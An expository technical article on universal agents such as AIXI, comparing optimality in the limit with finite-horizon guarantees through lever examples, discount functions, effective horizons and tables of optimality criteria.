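# Optimality in the limit and over finite horizons for universal agents such as AIXI

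## What is a universal agent, and where does the horizon enter?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment from a very large class, usually all environments that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes how to extrapolate from data whose source is unknown, with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects play out over many steps. Nobody can build AIXI because no program can compute its choices exactly, but it serves as a reference point. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory around AIXI as a formal account of intelligent action in unknown environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,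 2026) places AIXI at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence.

Some theorems about universal agents show that an agent's performance approaches the best possible as time goes to infinity. Others bound how far an agent falls short over a fixed number of steps, by a stated time, or with a stated amount of computing. Comparing these results requires some definitions, including the horizon over which rewards count, which the rest of the theory does not determine.

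### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor or a goal-checking module supplies the reward. The model assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions, which fits a chess program better than it fits the robot.

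An agent's policy, written π, takes a history and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An environment takes a history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept; μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate. A universal agent's environment may depend on the whole history, whereas most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future. The environment may also contain traps, which are situations with low reward that no later action can escape.

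For example, suppose an agent has two actions, pulling a left lever or pulling a right lever. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever is either good, always giving 1, or a dud, always giving 0, so there are two candidate environments, one for each case. A history is a record such as "left, 0.6; left, 0.6; right, 1". "Always pull left" is a policy, and so is "pull right once, then stay with whichever lever gives the higher reward".

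The value of a policy is the reward to expect from it after a given history, with each future reward multiplied by a weight and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write γ_k for the weight on step k, Γ_t for the sum of all weights from step t onwards, and h for the history before step t. Then

V_μ^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E(γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) r_(t+2) + …),

where E is the expectation when π acts in μ from h onwards. If the weights are equal for m steps and zero afterwards, value at the start is simply average reward over those m steps. With a good right lever, "always left" then has value 0.6 and the policy of trying the right lever first has value 1. With a dud, "always left" still has 0.6, and the trial policy has 0.6(m − 1)/m, because it wastes one pull.

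A policy is optimal in an environment if no policy has a higher value there after any history. It is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the highest. "Always left" is 0.5-optimal when the right lever is good, but not 0.3-optimal. Leike explains that an optimal policy exists in every environment if rewards are bounded, the weights have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. When the environment is known, finding that policy is a planning problem. The planner works backward from the last step, choosing the best action at each point and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that assuming a known deterministic environment has "trivialized everything".

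### From short programs to AIXI

AIXI does not know its environment, so it starts with a prior belief about it, which Hutter bases on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the object on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a list of a million coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Likewise, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Using a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

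Each candidate environment ν receives a prior weight w(ν) of about 2^−K(ν), so one more bit of description halves the weight. This rule follows Occam's razor by favoring simple explanations, but it leaves some weight on every candidate. The weights sum to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, cautions against taking the usual name, "universal prior", at face value. No prior is universal in the sense of being free of inductive assumptions, and those assumptions have no absolute justification.

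The weighted average of all the candidates is the mixture ξ:

ξ(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t).

The agent uses the mixture to predict what each course of action will bring. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes the weights as the agent's credences in its hypotheses. After each percept, the agent updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight of each environment ν by the percept's probability under ν and dividing by its probability under ξ. The weight of a deterministic environment that predicted a different percept becomes zero. A random environment that gave the percept a low probability loses weight but stays in the mixture.

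Suppose the shortest program for the good-lever environment is three bits longer than the one for the dud. The good-lever environment then has one-eighth the prior weight of the dud, so the weights are 1/9 and 8/9 if these are the only candidates. Pulling the left lever never changes these weights, because both environments predict the same 0.6. A single pull of the right lever reveals which environment the agent is in.

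AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Hutter's formula for the action at step t is

a_t = arg max_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_t+1) Σ_(e_t+1) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q),

where the last sum runs over every program q that turns the actions a_1…a_m into the percepts e_1…e_m.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum excludes programs that contradict the actual history, so updating by Bayes' rule needs no separate step. Adding 2^−ℓ(q) over the remaining programs gives the weight of one possible course of events. The bracket holds the reward the agent would collect in that course of events from now until the end of its life. Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might send back, and each max over an action picks the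 agent's best reply. The two alternate because the agent sees e_t before it chooses a_(t+1). The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The environment then responds, and the agent repeats the calculation with a longer history.

This version sums over programs, whereas the mixture above sums over environments with weights 2^−K(ν). Leike treats the two definitions as equivalent, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes them as agreeing up to a multiplicative constant for sequence prediction. AIXI's class of environments is also slightly wider than "all computable environments". According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), it contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, even if these sum to less than 1.

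### Why the agent needs a horizon

This construction does not fix the lifetime m. In his 2000 paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter called the choice of lifespan or horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

Setting m to infinity does not remove the problem, because an infinite sum of rewards may diverge. If the right lever is the good one, always pulling right yields 1 + 1 + 1 + … and always pulling left yields 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + …. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them no longer favours the right lever. Using average reward also fails, because any finite stretch of an infinite future does not affect the average. A policy that pulls left for a million years and then switches to the right lever ties with one that pulls right from the start.

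Hutter gives a more troubling example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent earns nothing on working days, but after √l consecutive days of work it may take l days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100, which earns 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would earn about 73. If it lives for 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for the first 100. The longer the life, the later the holiday starts, and an agent that plans for an infinite life keeps working and earns nothing. This happens even if the agent knows the environment perfectly.

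The original AIXI therefore has a fixed, finite lifetime. Hutter had in mind actions and percepts of around 2^16 bits per cycle and a lifetime of around 2^32 (four billion) cycles. At that scale the agent can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible percepts and cannot rely on exact repetition, and Hutter wrote that he was interested only in theorems that hold under such conditions. He also considered a moving window, in which the agent at every step maximises the next h rewards. In a series of chess games, a window much longer than a game works as well as a full lifetime, but a window of one move produces very bad chess. With a moving window, however, the agent may abandon at one step the plan it made at the step before.

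Later versions mostly replace the fixed end date with a discount function, a sequence of nonnegative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … with a finite sum. Since no reward exceeds 1, the weighted total is finite for every policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the common geometric form, γ_k = γ^k for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step. In Leike's version, the weight on a reward depends only on the step at which it arrives, so the agent has no reason to revise its plans merely because time has passed. Setting the weights to 1/m up to step m and zero afterwards gives a fixed lifetime again, so the original AIXI is a special case.

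Discounting makes the sums finite, but someone still has to choose the discount function. Hutter wrote in 2000 that exponential discounting "is no real solution", because it introduces its own effective horizon. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed length.

The effective horizon makes this hidden choice measurable:

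H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε.

The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after time t that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Rewards beyond it can change a policy's value by at most ε. For geometric discounting with γ = 11/12, H_t(0.05) is 35 steps at every t. With other discount functions, the horizon can shrink or grow as t increases.

In the lever example, whether the agent should try the right lever depends on this number. Suppose the agent has m steps left and gives weight 1/9 to the right lever being good and 8/9 to its being a dud. Staying on the left earns 0.6m. Trying the right lever first earns m with probability 1/9. With probability 8/9, it earns nothing on the first step and 0.6 on each of the other m − 1. The trial has the higher expected reward only if m is greater than 12. Under geometric discounting, the corresponding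 condition is that γ is greater than 11/12.

The horizon needed to justify trying the lever grows quickly with complexity. If the program for the good-lever environment is d bits longer than the one for the dud, the trial is worthwhile only when the horizon exceeds 1.5 · 2^d steps, which is 1,536 steps for ten bits and about 1.6 million for twenty. The prior and the horizon therefore have to be judged together, because a horizon long enough to test simple possibilities may be far too short for complicated ones. AIXI has no added bonus for novelty. It explores when the information is likely to raise its later rewards, and a short horizon leaves few steps in which to use that information.

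Hutter wrote in 2003 that the choice of m might matter little, as long as m was large enough and simple to describe, or might be a central topic for AIXI and for planning in general.

### Bayes-optimal and actually optimal

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value under the agent's own mixture ξ. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but that does not make it optimal in the true environment μ.

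Suppose the right lever is good and the agent has a horizon of ten steps. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls the left lever all ten times and gets a value of 0.6, when it could have got 1. The agent reasons correctly and predicts the left lever's results perfectly. But it is wrong about the right lever, and because it never pulls that lever, its experience won't correct the error.

The value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, so a policy can have a high average and still lose a lot in an environment with little weight. An agent told in advance which environment it faced would have an average value of 1/9 · 1 + 8/9 · 0.6, or about 0.644. The ten-step agent, which isn't told, gets only 0.044 less on average over its prior, but 0.4 less if the right lever is good. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's optimality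 the same way. AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

Whether AIXI converges to optimal behaviour depends on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results by Leike, Hutter and Orseau in which a badly chosen universal prior keeps AIXI from ever converging.

A longer horizon fixes the lever example, since an agent with a horizon of 13 or more steps tries the right lever at once. In 2000 Hutter expected a long enough horizon or a general enough prior to remove most problems of balancing exploration against reward. His own HeavenHell example is an exception. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0, and two candidate environments differ in which action leads where. Any policy with a deterministic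 first action gets no reward in one of them, and a coin toss only evens out the risk. No choice of the horizon m helps, because the agent learns which environment it is in too late to use the information.

### Three quantities that can go to infinity

"In the limit" can refer to how long the agent has run, how far ahead it looks, or how much computation it uses for each decision. A result about one of these need not hold for the others.

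Time lived, t, is the number of steps in the agent's history. Kim and Lee's criterion holds the discount function fixed and asks whether, as t grows, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value eventually stays at or below ε. In the lever example, an agent with γ = 0.9 pulls left at step 1 and still pulls left at step 1,000,000, because it has learned nothing about the other lever from its pulls.

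Looking further ahead makes it a different agent, one that pulls the right lever at step 1 when γ = 0.95. Fixed-lifetime results can blur the difference between growing older and planning further ahead, because m is both the age the agent will reach and the length of its first plan. Hutter calls an agent self-optimising if its average reward over m steps approaches the best possible average as m goes to infinity. Each m defines a different AIXI, whose first plan covers all m steps, so the result does not by itself show that any single agent improves with age.

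Computation is a separate issue, because AIXI's definition sets no limit on it. A faster computer would not help the ten-step agent at the levers, since it already calculates its best policy exactly. For agents that could be run in practice, limited computation restricts both which hypotheses they can consider and how far ahead they can plan. AIXItl, Hutter's bounded variant, needs computing time of the order of t · 2^l, where l limits the length of programs and t limits their running time (t is not the agent's age here). Each additional bit of permitted length therefore doubles the computing time. Planning further ahead also takes more computation. With two levers and three possible rewards, a planner that lists every course of events over 12 steps must consider 6^12 of them, or about 2.2 billion.

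## What does optimality in the limit promise that a finite-horizon guarantee does not, and the reverse?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot act optimally from the first step, because it needs time to learn. *AIXIjs* concludes that one can judge such an agent only in the limit, because learning time varies between environments and no fixed deadline suits them all. A finite-horizon guarantee sets a deadline anyway. A policy can satisfy either kind of guarantee and fail the other badly. The two guarantees coincide, up to a small error, when the finite-horizon one holds at every late step and covers enough of the future.

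### Optimality in the limit

Limit criteria concern the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy:

Δ_t = V*_μ(h) − V_μ^π(h).

Here h is the agent's own history before step t, and V*_μ(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. The comparison therefore starts the optimal policy from the agent's current position, after any mistakes it has already made. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent in an inescapable trap has a gap of zero, because no policy could do better from inside it.

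The definition of value divides by Γ_t, the discount weight that remains at step t. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that without this division, every policy's value would shrink to zero and all limit results would be trivial. With γ = 0.9, all the rewards from step 100 onwards have a combined weight below 0.0003, so even a terrible policy's value would appear to approach the optimal value.

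A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class, Δ_t → 0 with probability 1. It is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap E[Δ_t] → 0 for every μ. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n → 0 with probability 1 for every μ. The weak version lets an agent make serious errors on a vanishing fraction of steps. Lattimore and Hutter proposed it because they consider such errors necessary for learning the true environment.

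Strong optimality implies the other two, because if a quantity between 0 and 1 goes to zero with probability 1, so do its expectation and its running average. But neither of the weaker criteria implies the other.

Leike gives an example that separates strong optimality from low total loss and shows that weak optimality does not imply optimality in mean. One lever always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Under geometric discounting, the gap at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ, so the gap never converges to zero. Nothing is random, so the expected gap doesn't converge to zero either. But each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps, and the first million steps contain only 20 bad pulls. The average gap over those steps is therefore at most about 0.00002, and it keeps falling as the number of steps grows.

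An example of the opposite case is an agent that divides time into blocks, with block j running from step 2^j to step 2^(j+1) − 1. At the start of block j, the agent pulls the bad lever with probability 1/j, then repeats its choice until the block ends. The expected gap in block j is at most 1/j, so the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean. Yet the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so with probability 1 the agent pulls the bad lever in infinitely many blocks. By the end of each of these blocks, the block makes up about half of all steps so far, which raises the average gap back to roughly 1/2 or more.

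Each criterion has an ε-version, which lets the agent fall short permanently by up to ε. Kim and Lee define strong asymptotic ε-optimality by the condition lim sup Δ_t ≤ ε with probability 1, so the gap exceeds any given level above ε only finitely often. The weak ε-version applies the same bound to the running average of the gap, so it allows either a permanent gap of ε or a gap of 1 on a fraction ε of all steps.

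A family of agents can include a suitable one for every ε without including one that is strongly optimal. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, which predicts its own future reward without modelling the environment, takes a random action with a fixed probability τ of at most ε(1 − γ)/10. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is at most one step in a thousand on average. Because τ never falls, a small loss remains forever at the levers, and a smaller ε requires a different agent.

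### Histories the agent did not choose

All these criteria test an agent only on histories it has produced itself. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) studied a stronger property, which in its discounted form allows the past actions to be arbitrary. Kim and Lee express this with a "historic policy" π′. A policy π is self-optimising for π′ if, in every environment of the class, π's gap goes to zero along the histories that π′ produces. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this only when π′ is π itself, while the stronger property requires it for every π′.

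The levers of the previous section show the difference. The left lever always pays 0.6, and the right lever either always pays 1 or always pays 0. One policy pulls right at step 1, and from then on pulls right if its history contains a reward of 1 and left if not. It is optimal on its own history from step 2 onwards. But if it takes over from an agent that only ever pulled left, it keeps pulling left, and when the right lever pays 1, its gap stays at 0.4.

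One could repair the policy by having it try the right lever whenever the history contains no right pull. If the lever is a dud, the agent loses 0.6 · γ_t/Γ_t in value by trying it. This loss vanishes when the effective horizon grows without limit, because a single step then carries a shrinking share of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.06 at every age. No other policy avoids the problem, since both environments produce the same history while the agent pulls only the left lever, yet they call for opposite next pulls. Hutter's main positive example, a class of Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps visiting every state, also needs a growing horizon in the discounted case.

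Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fail to be self-optimising even when some policy is self-optimising. In their example, ε = 0.1 and episodes last two steps. Playing action 1 twice earns 1 at the end of the episode, playing it first and then switching earns 0, and opening with any other action earns 0.2. After opening with action 1, the historic policy repeats it only one time in ten, so AIQI learns that this opening earns 0.1 on average. It therefore opens with another action and earns 0.2, apart from rare random moves. This version of AIQI looks too few steps ahead to satisfy the conditions of Kim and Lee's theorem on strong ε-optimality, so the lever example gives the cleaner proof that strong optimality does not imply self-optimisation.

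### Guarantees with a deadline

A finite-horizon guarantee covers only the rewards of the next m steps. Let V_μ^(π,m)(h) be the part of policy π's value in environment μ, after history h, that comes from those steps. The policy is ε-optimal over m steps from h if no other policy's m-step value is more than ε higher. A guarantee from the start requires ε-optimality at step 1 in every environment of the class. A guarantee by a stated time T requires it at step T, usually with probability at least 1 − δ because the history up to T is random.

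A related kind of guarantee limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's sample complexity as the smallest number Λ such that, with high probability, the agent is ε-optimal on all but Λ steps in every environment of the class. They measure ε-optimality by value over the whole discounted future. With a bound of 1,000 bad steps, the last one could still occur at step 10^12.

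Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm, MERL, for a class of N arbitrary environments, with a bound that grows as N log² N. MERL explores whenever two of the remaining environments differ enough in the reward they predict for some policy. It discards an environment when the actual rewards differ too much from that environment's predictions. The method also works for an infinite class if a finite number of groups can cover it and environments in the same group give every policy nearly the same value after every history. The number of groups then replaces N in the bound.

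### One settling time for each environment, or one for all

The two kinds of theorem put "for every environment" in different places:

- Limit theorem: for every μ and every ε > 0, there is a time T after which Δ_t ≤ ε.
- Finite-time theorem: for the stated ε, there is a time T such that, for every μ, the agent is ε-optimal at T.

In a limit theorem, the time T may depend on the environment μ and on the random outcomes of the particular run, whereas in a finite-time theorem the same T must work for every environment in the class. A finite-time theorem usually also gives a formula for T.

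Suppose that in environment k the left lever always gives a reward of 0.6, while the right lever gives 0 for the first k pulls and 1 on every pull after that. The policy "always pull right" has a gap of zero from step k + 1 onwards, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all these environments. But if k is a million and γ = 0.9, its gap stays close to 0.6 for nearly all of the first million steps. Because k has no upper bound, no single deadline for closing the gap holds for this policy in every environment in the class.

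No policy solves this problem for the class of all computable environments. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, one action leads to permanent reward and the other to none. If the choice comes at step T, the two possible environments, which differ only in which action leads to reward, are identical until then. An agent that chooses the first action with probability p forgoes a fraction 1 − p of the reward at stake in one environment and a fraction p in the other. One of these fractions is at least one-half, for any T and any m. The outcome does not affect whether the agent meets the limit criteria, because the gap is zero in both environments from step T + 1 onwards.

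Counting bad steps is more lenient here, since only the choice and the few steps before it count as bad. Even so, Lattimore and colleagues conclude that no agent has a finite sample-complexity bound for all computable environments.

If the class is finite, the longest of the individual settling times works for every environment, provided we allow a small probability δ of failure. Hutter uses a similar step in an infinite class. He picks finitely many environments that carry all but a small part of the prior weight, and the longest of their settling times is still finite. A limit theorem therefore implies a common settling time for most of the prior, but it doesn't provide a value for that time. Leike compares optimality in mean to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) results, which bound the probability of a large error. PAC results normally include a time bound that is polynomial in 1/ε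 and 1/δ, but he notes that this is impossible in general environments.

A uniform guarantee can also weaken when it is transferred from one policy to another. Hutter shows that if some policy comes within D(m) of the best total reward over m steps in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy for those m steps comes within D(m)/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. If w(μ) = 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ, the bound is 1,024 times as large when K(μ) is 10 and about a million times as large when it is 20.

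### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Let π be a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments under geometric discounting. Suppose a second policy acts at random for 10^12 steps and then starts π with an empty history.

The second policy is still strongly asymptotically optimal. Let h be the history of the random phase. After it, π faces the environment μ_h, which responds to each new history as μ would if h came before it. Adding h as a constant to a program for μ gives a program for μ_h, so μ_h is computable and π's guarantee applies to it. Restarting π does not change the normalized values, because under geometric discounting the later weights are the original ones multiplied by a constant, which dividing by Γ_t removes. The gap therefore goes to zero with probability 1 after each possible h, and since there are only finitely many such histories,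 it goes to zero with probability 1 overall.

The same construction works for weak optimality and for optimality in mean. Leike proves that every countable class has a policy that is optimal in mean, so the argument is not vacuous. With other discount functions, a fresh start can be a mistake, because the restarted policy may plan over the horizon it would have at the first time step when the real horizon has grown. A policy that is self-optimising for every history needs no fresh start, because it can use the random history and still converge.

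An agent can act at random for its first 10^12 steps and still be optimal in the limit. If one lever pays 1 and another pays 0, the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step during this random phase, which lasts almost 32 years at a thousand actions per second. The phase could have any finite length, so limit optimality alone gives no bound on performance over any stated period.

Conversely, a policy can be optimal for T steps and then take the worst available action forever. It satisfies any guarantee that covers only the first T steps, but at the same two levers its gap is 1 at every later step. Its value at the start can still be close to optimal. According to a lemma in Leike's thesis, two policies that act alike from step t until step m differ in value at t by at most Γ_m/Γ_t. With γ = 0.9, a policy that acts optimally for 44 steps is therefore within 0.01 of the optimal value at step 1,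 however badly it acts afterwards. So a policy that is ε-optimal at the start need not remain ε-optimal. However, a policy with exactly the optimal value at the start acts optimally on every history it can reach.

Algorithms designed for good finite-time bounds show a milder form of this behaviour. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) studied finite-state tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. They point out that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee at accuracy ε can be suboptimal by ε/2 in every episode, and many such algorithms stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. A low bound on regret limits the total reward lost compared with the best policy, but it still allows an algorithm to choose the worst possible policy infinitely often, as long as it does so rarely enough.

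Finite-time guarantees can even be incompatible with each other. Dann and colleagues prove that, even with only two levers, no algorithm can guarantee both that its expected regret grows more slowly than time and that it makes only finitely many errors larger than a small ε. To keep regret low in every case, the agent must keep testing the lever that seems worse, and each test counts as another error.

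### Where the two kinds of guarantee meet

Suppose that at step t a policy is ε-optimal over the next m steps, and that m is at least the effective horizon H_t(ε′). Rewards after those m steps then contribute at most ε′ to any policy's value, so

V*_μ(h) ≤ (best m-step value) + ε′ ≤ V_μ^(π,m)(h) + ε + ε′ ≤ V_μ^π(h) + ε + ε′.

The gap over the infinite future is therefore at most ε + ε′. If the condition holds at every step from some time onwards, with probability 1 and in every environment in the class, the policy is strongly asymptotically (ε + ε′)-optimal. For example, when γ = 11/12, the effective horizon H_t(0.05) is 35 steps, so an agent that always comes within 0.05 of the best over its next 35 steps is within 0.1 of the best over its whole future. If the effective horizon grows with the agent's age, m must grow too.

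The reverse also holds for windows of this length. If the gap over the infinite future is at most ε, then the gap over the next m steps is at most ε + ε′. This can fail for shorter windows. In Hutter's example of work followed by holiday, an optimal agent in the middle of a long working spell earns nothing over the next few days, even if it could earn something by taking a short holiday immediately.

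A bound on the number of bad steps also gives a guarantee in the limit. If the gap exceeds ε on at most Λ steps, it exceeds ε only finitely often, so a sample-complexity bound implies strong asymptotic ε-optimality with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues strengthen this with a criterion called Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of errors above ε by a polynomial in 1/ε for all values of ε at once. The gap must then go to zero, again with probability at least 1 − δ, and a regret bound follows too. Their algorithm UBEV meets this criterion in the restarting tasks. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) does not assume a finite set of states. It proves asymptotic optimality for finite and compact classes of arbitrary environments and, when the environments are deterministic, also bounds the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than a set amount.

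| Criterion | What it controls | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero with probability 1 along the agent's own history | The settling time and all losses before it |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap goes to zero | Large errors forever, including long runs of them, if they become improbable |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average gap over time goes to zero with probability 1 | Infinitely many large errors, if they take up a vanishing share of time |
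| Strong asymptotic ε-optimality | The gap exceeds any level above ε only finitely often | The settling time and a permanent loss of up to ε |
| Self-optimising for every historic policy | The gap goes to zero even on histories that another policy produced | The settling time and all losses before it |
| ε-optimality over m steps at time T | Reward in the m steps from T onwards, to within ε | Everything before T and everything after those m steps |
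| Sample complexity Λ at accuracy ε | The number of steps with a gap above ε, with one bound for the class | When those steps come, how bad they are, and a permanent loss of up to ε |
| ε-optimality over at least H_t(ε′) steps, at every t ≥ T | The gap over the infinite future is at most ε + ε′ from T onwards | Losses before T and a permanent loss of up to ε + ε′ |

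## How far ahead must an agent look to come within ε of the infinite-horizon optimum?

If the discount weights have a finite sum, an agent that knows its environment can ignore every reward beyond the effective horizon, H_t(ε) steps ahead, and still come within ε of the optimal value. For one common discount function, this horizon is 459 steps at every age, while for another it reaches 99 million steps by the millionth step. Without discounting, there may be no finite horizon that is long enough.

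### The truncation lemma

Suppose two policies behave alike for k steps from step t, whatever happens in those steps. Split the value of either policy into two parts:

V_μ^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E(γ_t r_t + … + γ_(t+k−1) r_(t+k−1)) + (1/Γ_t) · E(γ_(t+k) r_(t+k) + …).

The first part is the same for both policies, because they act identically for those k steps and so give every course of events over them the same probability. The second part lies between 0 and Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t, because every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t. If k = H_t(ε), this bound is at most ε by the definition of the effective horizon. Leike credits the lemma to Tor Lattimore.

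The bound cannot be improved in general. If one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, two policies can pull the same lever for k steps, after which one always pulls the first lever and the other always pulls the second. Their values then differ by exactly Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t.

### What planning only that far costs

Suppose an agent makes one plan that maximises its expected discounted reward over the next H_t(ε) steps, and carries it out. As judged at step t, it loses at most ε compared with the infinite-horizon optimum, because rewards after those steps add at most ε to any policy's value.

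Most planners instead make a new plan at every step and carry out only its first action. One might expect these small errors to add up, but they do not if the weights stay attached to fixed dates. Let W_t be the largest weighted reward the agent can expect within its window at step t. After one step of the plan, the agent can still expect the rest of W_t by the old end of the window. The new window ends no earlier than the old one, and rewards are never negative, so

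W_t ≤ E(γ_t r_t + W_(t+1)).

Applying this repeatedly gives

W_t ≤ E(γ_t r_t + … + γ_(n−1) r_(n−1)) + E(W_n).

The last term is at most Γ_n, which goes to zero as n grows. The agent therefore collects at least W_t in expectation, even though it keeps changing its plan. Since W_t/Γ_t is within ε of the optimal value, the value the agent achieves is too. Replanning H_t(ε) steps ahead is therefore ε-optimal at every step.

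However, the guarantee applies to the environment the agent plans in, which for AIXI is the mixture ξ. In the earlier lever example, the left lever gives a reward of 0.6, and the right lever gives 1 with prior probability 1/9 and otherwise 0. With γ = 0.92, an agent that looks infinitely far ahead tries the right lever at once. An agent that looks 36 steps ahead, which covers all but 5% of the weight, never tries it, because doing so increases expected discounted reward only over a window of 39 steps or more. Its loss is only about 0.002 under the mixture, but 0.4 if the right lever is in fact good. A small truncation error can thus determine whether an agent explores, and the lemma does not bound how much reward the agent loses in the true environment by not exploring.

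### Effective horizons for common discount functions

To find an effective horizon, one solves Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε for k. Write L for ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 when ε = 0.01.

An agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps has m − t + 1 steps left at step t. If all steps have equal weight, it must plan for a fraction 1 − ε of the remaining steps, so its horizon shrinks as t increases.

With geometric discounting, the age t cancels out and the ratio is γ^k, so k must be at least L/ln(1/γ), where L = ln(1/ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives 458.2, so the agent must look 459 steps ahead.

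With power discounting, γ_t = t^−β for some β greater than 1, and Γ_t is approximately t^(1−β)/(β − 1). The horizon is then about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1) · t, which is proportional to the agent's age t. A steeper discount shortens the horizon. For ε = 0.01, it is 9,999t when β = 1.5, 99t when β = 2, and 9t when β = 3.

Subgeometric discounting, with γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, lies between the geometric and power cases. Here Γ_t is approximately 2e^(−√t), so the condition becomes √(t+k) ≥ √t + L. Squaring both sides gives

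H_t(ε) ≈ 2√t · L + L².

The corresponding entry in Leike's thesis lacks the factor of 2. At step 1,000,000 with ε = 0.01, the printed formula gives about 4,626 steps, which leaves out almost 10% of the remaining weight. The correct figure is 9,232 steps.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) also considers the discount 1/(t ln² t), which falls only slightly faster than 1/t. For this discount, Γ_t is approximately 1/ln t, so the horizon is about t^(1/ε).

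| Discount | Weight on step t | Effective horizon H_t(ε) | ε = 0.01, t = 1,000 | ε = 0.01, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 2,000,000 | 1/m up to step m, then 0 | (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) | 1,979,011 | 990,001 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | γ^t | L/ln(1/γ) | 459 | 459 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2√t · L + L² | 313 | 9,232 |
| Power, β = 2 | t^−2 | about (1/ε − 1) · t | about 99,000 | about 99,000,000 |
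| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | about t^(1/ε) | about 10^300 | about 10^600 |

Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a fixed look-ahead of 459 steps always covers 99% of the remaining discount weight. Under power discounting with β = 2, no fixed look-ahead does. A window of 99,000 steps misses 1% of the remaining weight at step 1,000, but 91% at step 1,000,000. Suppose that at step 1,000,000 the agent can either work unpaid for 99,000 steps and then receive a reward of 1 per step forever, or idle for a reward of 0.001 per step. The reward for working falls outside the window, so the agent idles and its value is about 0.91 below the optimum.

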